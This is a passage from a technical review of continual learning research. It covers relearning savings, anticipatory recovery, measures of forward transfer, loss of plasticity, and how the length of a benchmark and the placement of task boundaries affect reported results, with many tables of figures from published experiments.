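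A direct way to find out is to measure savings, meaning how much faster a model relearns something it once knew. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a language model with 1.5 billion parameters a set of invented facts, such as the element that belongs to a made-up name. A control version saw the same names and answers, but never together. Both versions then trained on unrelated new facts for 100 steps before Zhou taught them the original facts. The version that had once known the facts relearned each one in about 0.7 fewer updates than the control. A completely new fact took about four updates, so the saving was about 18%. A third version, which had learned a wrong answer for each name, had no advantage over the control, which suggests that the saving comes from having learned the fact, not from practice with the question.

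The experiment has the limitation that Murre and Dros described. When learning takes only four updates, relearning can't save many, so knowledge that takes thousands of examples to learn might show much larger savings, or none. The model had also only partly forgotten the facts when relearning began. Still, the result suggests that if private information is deleted by training a model until it stops giving the answer, the information may be easier to restore than it looks.

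Recovering a lost ability can also damage others. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes a language model that had partly lost its ability to solve one mathematics problem. Retraining on that problem raised its success rate from 11 out of 16 attempts to 16 out of 16, but its success on a related group of problems it had already mastered fell from 64 out of 64 to 23 out of 64.

### Recovery before the task returns

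When tasks repeat in a fixed order, a network can start to recover a forgotten task before seeing it again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with a billion parameters on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten gradient steps on each, and repeated the cycle five times. During the second cycle, the loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten in that cycle. When the researchers shuffled the order in each cycle, the loss kept rising until the article returned.

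They call this anticipatory recovery and measure it as

recovery score = (highest loss − loss just before the return) / (highest loss − loss just after the previous training)

A score of 0 means the model recovered nothing before the article came back, and a score of 1 means it recovered everything. Larger models clearly recovered more, with a sharp increase between 160 million and 410 million parameters. Recovery appeared in cycles of 10 to 200 articles and in some image models.

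The model never saw two articles together, so it could not have learned the order from the text. Yang and colleagues found that articles close together in the cycle came to have similar effects on the weights, so training on one lowers the loss on its neighbours, including the one that comes next. They reproduced the effect in a toy model in which, as with fast and slow weights, one set of weights adapts at once to the current item and another changes slowly.

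This helps a learner that is judged on its errors along the stream. With 100 articles, the average loss on each article just before training on it, over cycles two to five, was 1.03 when the order was fixed and 1.51 when it was shuffled. However, the articles were identical in every cycle, and recovery weakened when the researchers varied the text slightly. The effect also requires old tasks to return in a regular order rather than at random. A listener whose moods follow a weekly routine might provide such an order.

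### What a learner needs in order to recover

Few-shot tests make recovering old knowledge much easier than it would be in a task-free stream. The experimenter picks an old task, supplies correctly labelled examples of it and resets the network after each test. In a task-free stream, the learner has to detect without being told that an old task has returned, and detection errors hurt performance in the experiments on ODIN and TAME. If two tasks give the same input different labels, the learner also has to recover one task's answers without overwriting the other's.

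Inamdar and colleagues suggest that users may not need to replay every old task during training if they can adapt to one old task when they need it. This would save computation but not necessarily storage, because someone must either keep labelled examples of each task or collect new ones when the task returns. The researchers count examples per class in their discussion, so five-shot recovery on a ten-class task takes 50 labelled images.

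The model also makes mistakes while it recovers. If it predicts each item before receiving its label, as in the music app, model A in the table makes about one more error on each return than if it had started at its final accuracy (0.60 + 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.06), and model B makes about 1.8 more. Over a stretch of 50 songs, these extra errors lower accuracy by 2 and 3.6 percentage points. Over a stretch of only four songs, they make up a quarter and nearly half of all predictions. Errors during recovery are also serious when the first answer matters, as in a warning that a machine is about to fail.

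Some systems avoid forgetting by leaving old memories unchanged as they learn. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) compares a memory with separate, frozen parts against one with shared parameters. After 40 items were written one after another, retention of the first item was still about 0.82 in the separate memory, its starting level, but had fallen to 0.48 in the shared one. A penalty like EWC's did not slow the decline. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that an ordinary network can also resist forgetting if its features are already cleanly separated and each update keeps them that way. It tests this by retraining a network back and forth between two patterns on part of its input range and checking whether the original pattern survives in the rest.

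Separate storage still leaves the problem of choosing the right part of the memory for each input, as with the expert-based methods.

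## Does forgetting less help a model learn the next task?

The earlier calculation of when memory helps included only tasks that return. Old knowledge might also help a model learn new tasks, an effect called forward transfer. For example, a network that can tell cats from dogs may need fewer photographs to learn to tell lions from tigers. Experiments on robots and on images have given opposite results on whether methods that forget less also adapt faster to new tasks, largely because they measured forward transfer differently.

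### Three ways to measure forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the model on each task just before it trains on that task. If R(i, j) is again the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and b_j is the accuracy of a randomly initialised network on task j, then over T tasks

forward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [R(j−1, j) − b_j], summed from j = 2 to T

Testing accuracy on the next task before training on it works when all tasks share the same outputs, as with rotated digits. When each task has its own output layer, the next task's layer is still untrained, so accuracy is at chance however good the rest of the network is. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected little transfer on this measure when the model's only information about a task is its number. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) has the same problem in class-incremental learning, where the measure stays near zero, so it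 tests the network's features instead.

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, compare learning speeds. They average a learner's success rate over the whole time it trains on a task, call this A, and do the same for a network that learns the task from scratch, which gives A_scratch. Then

forward transfer = (A − A_scratch) / (1 − A_scratch)

A score of 1 means the learner succeeded from the first step, 0 means it learned as fast as a new network, and a negative score means it learned more slowly.

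In *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measure forward transfer with a k-shot probe. Before each new task, they freeze the network's features, meaning everything below its output layer, and fit a temporary linear classifier on top using k labelled examples of each new class. They take the classifier's test accuracy as the forward transfer, then discard the classifier and continue training as usual.

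The three measures can give conflicting results for the same networks. Suppose the next task is to tell two new kinds of image apart, and three networks each get a new output layer for it. One network starts from scratch, one learned earlier tasks with plain training, and one learned them with a strong penalty on changing important weights.

| | Before training | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | k-shot probe |
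|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 50% | 55% | 70% | 85% | 90% | – |
| Plain training | 50% | 60% | 84% | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| With penalty | 50% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 68% | 64% |

Before training on the new task, both experienced networks are at chance, so their forward transfer is 0 on Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure. If accuracy changes steadily within each round, the average over the four rounds is 70% for the network with no earlier training, 76% for the plain network and 64% for the penalised one. On learning speed, the plain network therefore scores (76 − 70) / 30 = 0.2 and the penalised network scores −0.2. On the probe, however, the penalised network does better, with 64% against 58% for the plain one.

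The penalised network leads after one round because it starts with better features. It then stalls because the penalty keeps it from adjusting those features to the new task.

### Robot tasks in sequence

The Continual World benchmark uses ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as hammering, closing a faucet and unplugging a peg. The agent learns by trial and error for a million steps on each task, and goes through the ten tasks twice. It is told when the task changes and has a separate output layer for each task.

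Wołczyk and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with seven continual learning methods. They defined forgetting as the drop in success rate between the end of training on a task and the end of the whole sequence.

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Equal penalty on all weights (L2) | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
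| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 0.51 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| Variational continual learning | 0.48 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| Replay of all past data | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Six methods nearly eliminated forgetting, and five of them learned new tasks more slowly than a new network would have. The exception was PackNet, which freezes the weights each task needs and leaves the others free for later tasks. It needs the number of tasks in advance to divide up the network.

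None of the methods captured all the transfer available between the tasks. When each task was paired with the single earlier task that prepared the agent best for it, transfer averaged 0.46, more than twice what fine-tuning or PackNet averaged over two passes through the ten tasks. Both methods also transferred less on the second pass, although the agent had already trained on every task. Fine-tuning's transfer fell from 0.32 to 0.08, and PackNet's from 0.21 to 0.17.

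Forgetting was part of the problem. In some sequences of three tasks, A helps with C, while B, which comes between them, helps less or does harm. An agent that remembered A perfectly should learn C at least as well after A and B as after A alone. Fine-tuned agents learned C less well after A and B, and the continual learning methods often did no better than fine-tuning. Memory may still be useful for new tasks, but these experiments show that the usual ways of protecting it slow learning more than the memory speeds it up.

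Two features of the experiment may have made the loss of transfer look larger. The researchers chose each method's settings to maximise the final success rate, which favours strong protection against forgetting, and a weaker penalty might have transferred better. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) points out that the original tasks also had faulty reward functions, which a later version of the simulator fixed.

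### Where the transfer comes from

In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022), the same group ran all 100 ordered pairs of the ten tasks and carried over one component of the agent at a time from the first task to the second. The agent's learning algorithm trains an actor network, which chooses the movements, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward each movement will lead to. The agent also explores for 10,000 steps at the start of each task, normally with random movements.

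Reusing the critic's weights gave the most transfer, 0.20 on average, compared with 0.09 for exploring with the old policy and 0.06 for reusing the actor's weights. Carrying over all three gave 0.35, the sum of the separate effects. However, the critic's old weights helped only when training could change them. When the critic kept its old features frozen and trained only its output layer, transfer fell to −1.29 on average and was negative for all 100 pairs.

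This suggests protecting the actor, which has to perform the old tasks later, and leaving the critic free to learn. Penalising changes to the critic more strongly did not help, and beyond a certain strength the penalty lowered performance. The researchers protected the actor with behavioural cloning, which stores some situations from each old task with the actor's choices in them, and penalises the actor for choosing differently. This made no difference to transfer with two tasks. With ten tasks, transfer was 0.41, against 0.31 for fine-tuning, perhaps because the model has learned more that is worth keeping over a longer sequence.

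Old policies also helped with exploration. At the start of a task, the agent can try each of its old policies and explore with whichever earns the most reward. On the 20-task sequence, this raised EWC's transfer from −0.14 to 0.28. The full method, ClonEx-SAC, combines cloning with this exploration. It reached a final success rate of 87%, compared with PackNet's 80%. Its forward transfer was 0.54, close to the reference value, which rises to 0.55 when the calculation allows for better exploration.

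In this case, remembering clearly helped with new tasks, because the agent could explore with the old policies it had kept. But it stored data from every task, and it needed a signal at the start of each task to begin trying those policies.

### Image sequences and k-shot probes

Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on six sequences of 5 to 100 tasks. Four of the sequences divide the classes of standard image collections into tasks. The other two, CLEAR10 and CLEAR100, contain images of the same classes, ordered by year. For every sequence except the 100-task one, they also trained versions that started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

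For each sequence, the rank correlation between less forgetting and better k-shot transfer was calculated across all methods and runs. A correlation of 1 means the two measures rank the runs in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Sequence | Tasks | From scratch, k = 5 | From scratch, k = 20 | Pre-trained, k = 5 | Pre-trained, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
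| Split CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 Superclasses | 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| CLEAR10 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| CLEAR100 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Split ImageNet | 100 | 0.85 | 0.79 | – | – |

Including the results for k = 10, 26 of the 33 correlations were above 0.5. They were weakest on CIFAR-100 Superclasses, where every task contains one class from each of the same 20 groups. That is surprising, since these tasks have a lot in common. It may be because several methods forgot nearly the same amount there, which makes their ranking unreliable.

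The correlations don't show that forgetting less caused the better transfer. The two methods that usually came out best, joint training on all tasks so far and a version of first-order MAML, both trained on all the past data. A network that keeps seeing many kinds of image will forget less, but it will also learn more general features from the variety. EWC, which stores no old images, is a cleaner test, but the researchers ran it only on the five tasks of Split CIFAR-10. Compared with plain training, it reduced forgetting from 32 to 22 points and raised 10-shot probe accuracy from 71.6% to 74.3%, with uncertainties of about two points on each score. The ten-example tests in *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* suggest this gain may not last, since EWC did well on five tasks there but got worse at learning new ones over 20.

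In another awkward case, with pre-trained networks, one method transferred better than joint training and MAML despite forgetting more of the sequence. It trained a new classifier before changing the features, then updated the whole network in small steps. Chen and colleagues explain the result by showing that this method had forgotten less of ImageNet than the other methods. That is plausible, but it means someone has to decide which old knowledge counts before using forgetting to predict how well a model will learn the next task.

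Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, come closer to isolating the effect of forgetting. They trained a network on 19 tasks of five classes each and tested its features on a twentieth, unseen task. Even with plain training, the features became steadily better for the unseen task, which fits earlier claims that forgetting does little harm to a network's features. But the researchers also saved a copy of the network after each task and combined the copies' features. The copies had learned from the same data in the same way but together had forgotten nothing, and their combined features were substantially better for the unseen task. Some of that lead may come from the ensemble's larger size, but the comparison is still stronger evidence than a correlation would be that forgetting slows the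 build-up of useful features.

### Why both results can hold

The robot experiments measured how fast an agent learns while protection against forgetting constrains it, whereas the probes measured the features learned under protection, with the protection switched off. Chen and colleagues chose probes to keep that constraint from affecting the measurement. They accept that forgetting less trades off against learning the next task when accuracy is measured after constrained training.

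Their own results on Split ImageNet, the 100-task sequence, show the difference within a single set of runs:

| Method | Average forgetting | Accuracy on each task right after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 54.6 points | 72.2% |
| A-GEM | 50.5 points | 71.7% |
| Replay of 10 images per class | 27.6 points | 69.7% |
| Joint training on all tasks so far | 16.8 points | 73.6% |
| First-order MAML on all tasks so far | 10.6 points | 71.9% |

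Forgetting varied by a factor of five, and its rank correlation with probe accuracy was about 0.8. Accuracy after full training varied by only four points and did not show a similar correlation with forgetting. Replay halved forgetting but scored 2.5 points lower than plain training on new tasks. With hundreds of images per class, each network could learn most of what it needed from the new task alone, so better starting features made little difference.

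Probes on frozen features may also be the wrong test for some learners. In the robot experiments, the critic transferred well when its old features could change and very poorly when they were frozen, so a linear probe would have missed most of its value.

### Which measure matters without task boundaries

For a learner that has to adapt online, learning speed is a more relevant measure than how well a classifier does on the learner's frozen features, because the protection against forgetting is always on and mistakes count while the model learns. The Continual World score adds up performance during training, much as the stream loss does. If a penalty makes a music app slow to follow a listener's new taste, it doesn't help her that a researcher could fit a good classifier to the app's frozen features.

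The probe shows what such a learner could gain if a temporary copy adapted freely while the original weights stayed protected. The fast weights in Continual-MAML work roughly this way. But adapting is easier in the probe than in a stream, because the probe provides an equal number of labelled examples for every new class, all from the new task. A task-free learner has to notice the change first, and may still be training on a mixture of examples from the old and new tasks.

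Neither experiment directly tested the task-free case. The robot agent was told which task it was doing, and Wołczyk and colleagues list their reliance on task boundaries as a limitation. Chen and colleagues' networks were also told the task, except on the two CLEAR sequences, where all the tasks shared one output layer. There was little forgetting on CLEAR, since accuracy on earlier years mostly rose with later training, so the correlations there mainly compare how much the methods improved on old data. The near-future accuracy results on photo streams are closer to the task-free case. Networks that replayed the whole past did well on them, which favours retention, at least when the learner has plenty of storage and computation.

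### When earlier tasks make the next one harder

Retention can only help if the old knowledge is useful, or at least harmless. Chen and colleagues say that in their experience tasks that hurt each other are very rare. *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) reports many such tasks among simulated robot tasks from the same collection that Continual World uses. A new network could learn to push an object past a wall, but one that had first learned to sweep an object into a hole failed completely, even with plain fine-tuning and no protection against forgetting. That network then learned a third task quite well, so it had not simply lost its plasticity. The failure depended on the order of the tasks.

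The researchers then compared methods on a sequence chosen because its tasks interfere strongly. Transfer here is the success rate after training minus the success rate of a network trained from scratch.

| Method | Forgetting | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.504 | −0.500 |
| ClonEx-SAC | 0.005 | −0.513 |
| Reset & Distill | 0.008 | −0.041 |

ClonEx-SAC had the best transfer in Continual World, but in Ahn and colleagues' experiments it eliminated forgetting without improving transfer. The two results don't quite contradict each other, because Ahn and colleagues used only tasks that a new network learns almost perfectly. Their transfer measure can therefore show harm but hardly any benefit, and it doesn't account for how quickly the agent learned. On a sequence with little interference, ClonEx-SAC's transfer score was −0.057.

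Reset & Distill trains a freshly initialised network on each task, then trains a second network to imitate both it and the earlier ones. This avoids interference by giving up forward transfer altogether. When the researchers let the new network draw on stored knowledge, it again failed to learn the second of three tasks. The method also requires knowing when each task begins, because it resets the network at that point.

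Some forgetting may be useful even when the task never changes. *Forgetting is Everywhere* found that, across several kinds of deep learning, networks learned most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting.

### Evidence from pre-trained models

Retaining old skills helps most clearly when the new task contains the old one. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) examines agents that have useful skills when they begin a new task. Early in fine-tuning, an agent sees only part of the task, and it can lose the skills it will need in the rest. Methods for preventing forgetting improved results on the new task in every environment tested. They also doubled the best previous score for neural networks in NetHack, a dungeon game where an agent must survive the early levels to reach the later ones.

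In other studies, large differences in forgetting have gone with small differences in transfer. *GRID* (2025) describes a method that trains prompts for T5 language models over long sequences of tasks. It forgot 13.8 tasks on average, while an earlier method, Progressive Prompts, forgot 78.7. Forward transfer improved only from −4.45 to −2.16 on average over six models, and it got worse on one of them. In *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), peak forgetting ranged from 0.03 to 10.2 decibels of image quality across three methods, but on tasks they had not yet trained on, all three scored between 2 and 2.7 decibels above a reference model trained from scratch. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026) reports a trade-off for language models, in which some methods improve forward transfer but do worse on earlier tasks.

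The method used to reduce forgetting also affects whether a language model learns the next task more slowly. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, small models pre-trained on English forgot less when they learned Spanish in smaller steps, but they needed more steps to reach the same level of Spanish. With replay, they could take large steps and still forget little.

*TFGN* (2026) tests pre-training on a sequence of text domains without replay or task labels. Forgetting was close to zero, and training on Python code improved predictions on JavaScript and mathematics before the model had trained on either. Predictions on biology and Chinese text improved little or not at all. Like Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure, the paper's transfer measure tests the model on a domain before training on it, but the baseline is the model's own prediction error after an initial stage of training on prose, rather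 than the score of an untrained network. Testing before training is informative because a language model always predicts the next token, whatever the domain. The result suggests that a task-free method can combine low forgetting with forward transfer, and that the amount of transfer depends on how much the domains have in common.

*Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that infers its context and reuses computations across tasks built from common parts. Learning nearly every task sped up learning of the next, and the model kept improving on old tasks after switching to new ones.

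Forgetting less probably helps most when the new task has few examples, as is the case just after an unmarked change. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) argues that with plenty of data, a model reaches its best performance on a task without help from earlier ones. It uses replay both to help the model learn the new task and to reduce forgetting of old ones.

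## Why do benchmarks with few tasks leave transfer and recovery under-tested?

Most of the test sequences described so far contain between 5 and 20 tasks. That is enough to show forgetting, a large effect that appears as soon as the second task begins, but it gives only weak evidence of whether a learner gets better at learning or can recover a task it trained on long ago. Results can even reverse with sequence length, as they did for elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in the few-shot tests by Inamdar and colleagues.

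### Five points make a poor trend line

Suppose a learner does improve with experience. Its accuracy on each new task, after a fixed number of examples, is on average 0.5 points higher than on the task before. Some tasks are harder than others and training involves chance, so the accuracies scatter around this rising line with a standard deviation of 5 points. An experimenter who fits a straight line to the accuracies on n successive tasks gets a slope with a standard error of

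5 / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

The expression under the root adds up the squared distances of the positions 1 to n from their midpoint. For five tasks it is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. It grows with the cube of n, so lengthening the sequence helps more than proportionally.

| Tasks | Standard error of the slope (points per task) | A true gain of 0.5, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.58 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
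| 20 | 0.19 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 29 |

With five tasks, the measured slope would be negative more than a third of the time, even though the learner is improving. With 20 tasks, this would happen about once in 200 experiments. A gain of 0.5 points per task could not last for 100 tasks, because it would add up to almost 50 points. But a stream that long would show where the gain levels off.

Real measurements of transfer are noisy too. *The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning* (2026) reports three runs, with different random seeds, of a model that learned 15 domains in sequence. The standard deviation of backward transfer across runs was below 4% of its mean. Forward transfer varied much more, mainly because one run was well above the other two.

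The usual way to reduce noise in a benchmark with few tasks is to average the results over many random task orders. If the runs are independent, averaging 40 orders of five tasks lowers the standard error from 1.58 to 0.25, which makes a gain of 0.5 just detectable. But this takes 200 rounds of training, and a single pass through 20 tasks gives a smaller error. Shuffling is also impossible when the order matters, as in a stream of dated photographs. And in any order of five tasks, the learner has at most four earlier tasks to draw on, so averaging cannot reveal an effect that begins at the fortieth task.

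### Loss of plasticity

The best-documented late effect is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time gradually becomes worse at learning new tasks. Forgetting instead lowers performance on old tasks.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) built very long sequences of tasks to look for this loss. Each task in Continual ImageNet is to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which gives about half a million possible tasks. Each task had 1,200 training images, and the network made 250 passes over them. Because the pairs are random, later tasks are no harder on average than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy means that the network has become worse at learning.

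The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen close to or below that of a linear model, which has no hidden layers. With some settings, accuracy rose over the first tasks before it fell, so a benchmark with only those tasks would have missed the decline.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time over 20 steps. It kept training on all the old classes, so forgetting played no part. After each step, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The first network was ahead initially, but it lost ground after 40 classes, or eight steps, and ended 5% behind at 100. A researcher who stopped at eight steps would have concluded that earlier learning helps.

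The effect also appeared on 800 versions of MNIST with differently scrambled pixels, where the network saw each image once and got no signal when the version changed, and in a simulated ant-like robot that had to relearn to walk whenever the floor's friction changed. With a standard learning algorithm, the robot's performance eventually collapsed even when the friction stayed the same.

Three changes inside the networks accompanied the loss. The weights kept growing, the units became more redundant, and more and more units stopped responding to any input. On the scrambled digits, up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks. The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, replaces such units as training goes on:

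1. For every hidden unit, the algorithm keeps a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. This is the unit's utility.
2. It leaves alone any unit that is younger than a set number of updates.
3. At a very low rate, it picks the unit with the lowest utility in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not disturb what the network already computes.

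In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a layer of 512 units lost about one unit every 200 updates. This completely removed the loss of plasticity, and it gave the best results on Continual ImageNet. Two simpler methods also held up over 5,000 ImageNet tasks. One penalises large weights, and the other, Shrink and Perturb, shrinks all the weights slightly and adds a little noise. Three standard tools, dropout, normalisation and the Adam optimiser, made the loss of plasticity worse on the scrambled digits.

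The evidence for loss of plasticity is strong because the effect appeared across many networks and settings. The evidence for the remedies is a little weaker. On Continual ImageNet, Dohare and colleagues chose each remedy's hyperparameters for the highest average accuracy over 5,000 tasks, and they reset the output layer whenever the task changed. A learner that sees its stream only once, without marked task boundaries, can't be tuned or reset this way.

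### How late is late?

Later experiments have looked for the same effect in language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and recorded how quickly the copy's error fell.

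All the models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters declined only after the seventh, when it had trained on 56 stretches of text and 280 billion tokens. The largest model first improved by more than 1.5%, because knowing other languages helped with the new one. Larger models began to decline later, but the delay grew less than in proportion to model size. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that an earlier test on models with more than a billion parameters used only eight tasks, which may be too few for the decline to appear.

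*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) reports a short experiment in which a model with half a billion parameters learned mathematics problems, programming and question answering in turn, and the later tasks became only mildly harder to learn. This is weak evidence about how a model would learn new tasks after years of training.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate plasticity loss. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) replaced abrupt task switches with gradual ones, for example by blending the pixels of one task into those of the next or by slowly changing the mixture of examples, and plasticity loss shrank substantially. They explain that an abrupt switch can leave the weights stuck at values that work poorly for the new task, whereas under gradual change the good values shift a little at a time and training can follow them. They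 also propose blending as a remedy for abrupt changes, but it requires examples of the next task before the switch is complete.

But gradual change does not seem to remove the problem. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found plasticity loss even when the mixture of languages stayed constant throughout training. In one of Dohare and colleagues' tests, a single bit of the input flipped from time to time, and the network's error still rose over 3 million examples.

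The loss of plasticity may also be partly reversible. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), units in networks trained in the ordinary way came to duplicate one another, and switching to continual backpropagation made them diverse again.

### Tasks with nothing to reuse

A long sequence of tasks can still be a poor test of transfer. The 800 scrambled versions of MNIST suit a study of plasticity because they are unrelated and equally hard, which makes a decline in performance easy to interpret. The same properties make them a poor test of whether a learner can reuse what it knows. Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020), in *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, make this objection to a stream of 2,500 tasks that other researchers derived from MNIST permutations.

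Veniat and colleagues ran into this problem with their own method, which builds a network from modules. For each new task, it looks for the most similar earlier task, reuses some of that task's modules and trains new ones for the rest. On two standard ten-task sequences, permuted MNIST and split CIFAR-100, it reused nothing and trained a separate network for every task, yet still had the best average accuracy. The tasks were distinct and came with plenty of data, so a method could do well without transfer.

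Plentiful training data also pushes scores close to the maximum. If a network trained from scratch reaches 98% on a task, perfect transfer can add at most 2 points, well below the 5-point scatter assumed above. In the ImageNet comparison by Chen and colleagues, the methods likewise scored nearly the same once they had trained fully on each task.

Veniat and colleagues designed a benchmark, CTrL, in which each stream of tasks tests one kind of transfer. Each of the five short streams starts with a task, continues with unrelated ones, and ends with a task that has a chosen relation to the first, or none. The score is the accuracy on the last task minus the accuracy of a network trained only on that task, so 0.3 means a gain of 30 percentage points.

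| Last task in the stream | EWC | Replay | Veniat and colleagues' modular network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first task again, with much less data | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| The first task again, with much more data | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| The first task with a different background colour | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The first task with its labels shuffled | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A task unrelated to any other | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

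The effects are large enough to see with five or six tasks. EWC keeps old knowledge well and benefits from it when the last task resembles the first, but it has little capacity left for a task that needs new learning. A single average over ten unrelated tasks would hide both facts. The modular network gained nothing when the background changed, because it can replace only its upper modules and a new background requires a new first module. *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (2021) reports a later modular method that did best on three of the streams, including the one where the background changed.

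The first stream in the table is close to a recovery test because an old task returns after four others, with few examples and under a new number. The learner must therefore infer that it has seen the task before. In most split benchmarks, no task returns, so they can measure whether the learner retains old knowledge but not whether it retrieves that knowledge when it becomes useful again.

CTrL also has a stream of 100 tasks, each made of five classes drawn at random from one of seven image collections. Training sets tend to get smaller towards the end of the stream, which favors a learner that needs less data as it gains experience. This also makes tasks harder over time, so the learner has to be compared with a separate network for each task rather than judged by the trend in its raw scores. The modular network beat the separate networks by 18 points, with less than half the memory.

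### The same stream, cut differently

CTrL marks every task boundary for the learner. Even when a benchmark doesn't, its scores still depend on the boundaries, and moving them can change the result.

As an extreme example, suppose the music app's listener is cheerful for 50 songs, tired for 50, and then repeats both moods. The app relearns her responses after every switch, so by the end it predicts only her tired responses. If an experimenter treats each stretch of 50 songs as a task, accuracy on both cheerful tasks has dropped from 100% to 0%, accuracy on the earlier tired task is still 100%, and average forgetting is 67 points. If the experimenter makes each task 100 songs long, the app's predictions are the same, but each test set contains both moods in equal parts. The app then scores 50% on the first task both when it finishes that task and at the end, so forgetting is zero.

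In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) found large differences of this kind in real data. They trained the same model to forecast 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider, split into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives about 31, 9 or 6 tasks. The table shows forecasting error (lower is better) and forgetting, meaning how much the error on old tasks rose.

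| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

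EWC has the highest error of the four with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. Plain fine-tuning forgets almost nothing with the two shorter cuts and a great deal with the longest. Some of this may come from how the data was prepared, because Filat and colleagues rescaled the target within each task, so a new cut also changes the scale of the errors. They also propose a check to run before training any model, which moves each boundary by up to a day and measures how much the differences between tasks change. This check rated the 9-day cut the most fragile and the 44-day cut the most robust, even though the 44-day cut produced the unusual results.

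Korte and colleagues studied the question on a stream they controlled completely. A small teacher network produces the right answers, and its weights drift slowly along a fixed path. A student network learns to imitate it. The researchers picked 5, 10 or 50 evenly spaced points on the path as tasks and divided the same 10,000 training examples among them. At the end they measured the student's error on every task.

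Dividing the stream more finely, into 50 tasks, changed which parts the student retained. Its error was higher on tasks that differed a lot from the last one and lower on tasks that resembled it, even those from much earlier in the stream. Presenting the tasks in reverse order reversed this pattern, and shuffling them removed it. A longer path, with more change along the way, raised the final error. Changes to the teacher's output layer caused more forgetting than changes to its earlier layers.

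The three cuts contain different data, though, because a student with five tasks trains on five frozen versions of the teacher and a student with 50 tasks trains on 50. The experiment therefore shows that the cut affects what a network learns, whereas the music app example shows that the cut can change the score of a network that learned exactly the same things. Korte and colleagues expect the second effect for any method that ignores boundaries in training, with the same error on each example under every cut but different forgetting and transfer scores.

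They then checked what 14 families of benchmarks tell their users. All of them specify how the stream presents the data, for example in blocks or in chronological order. Much less is known about the content:

- Only one family, the LIBERO robot tasks, declares which factors vary within a group of tasks and which stay fixed.
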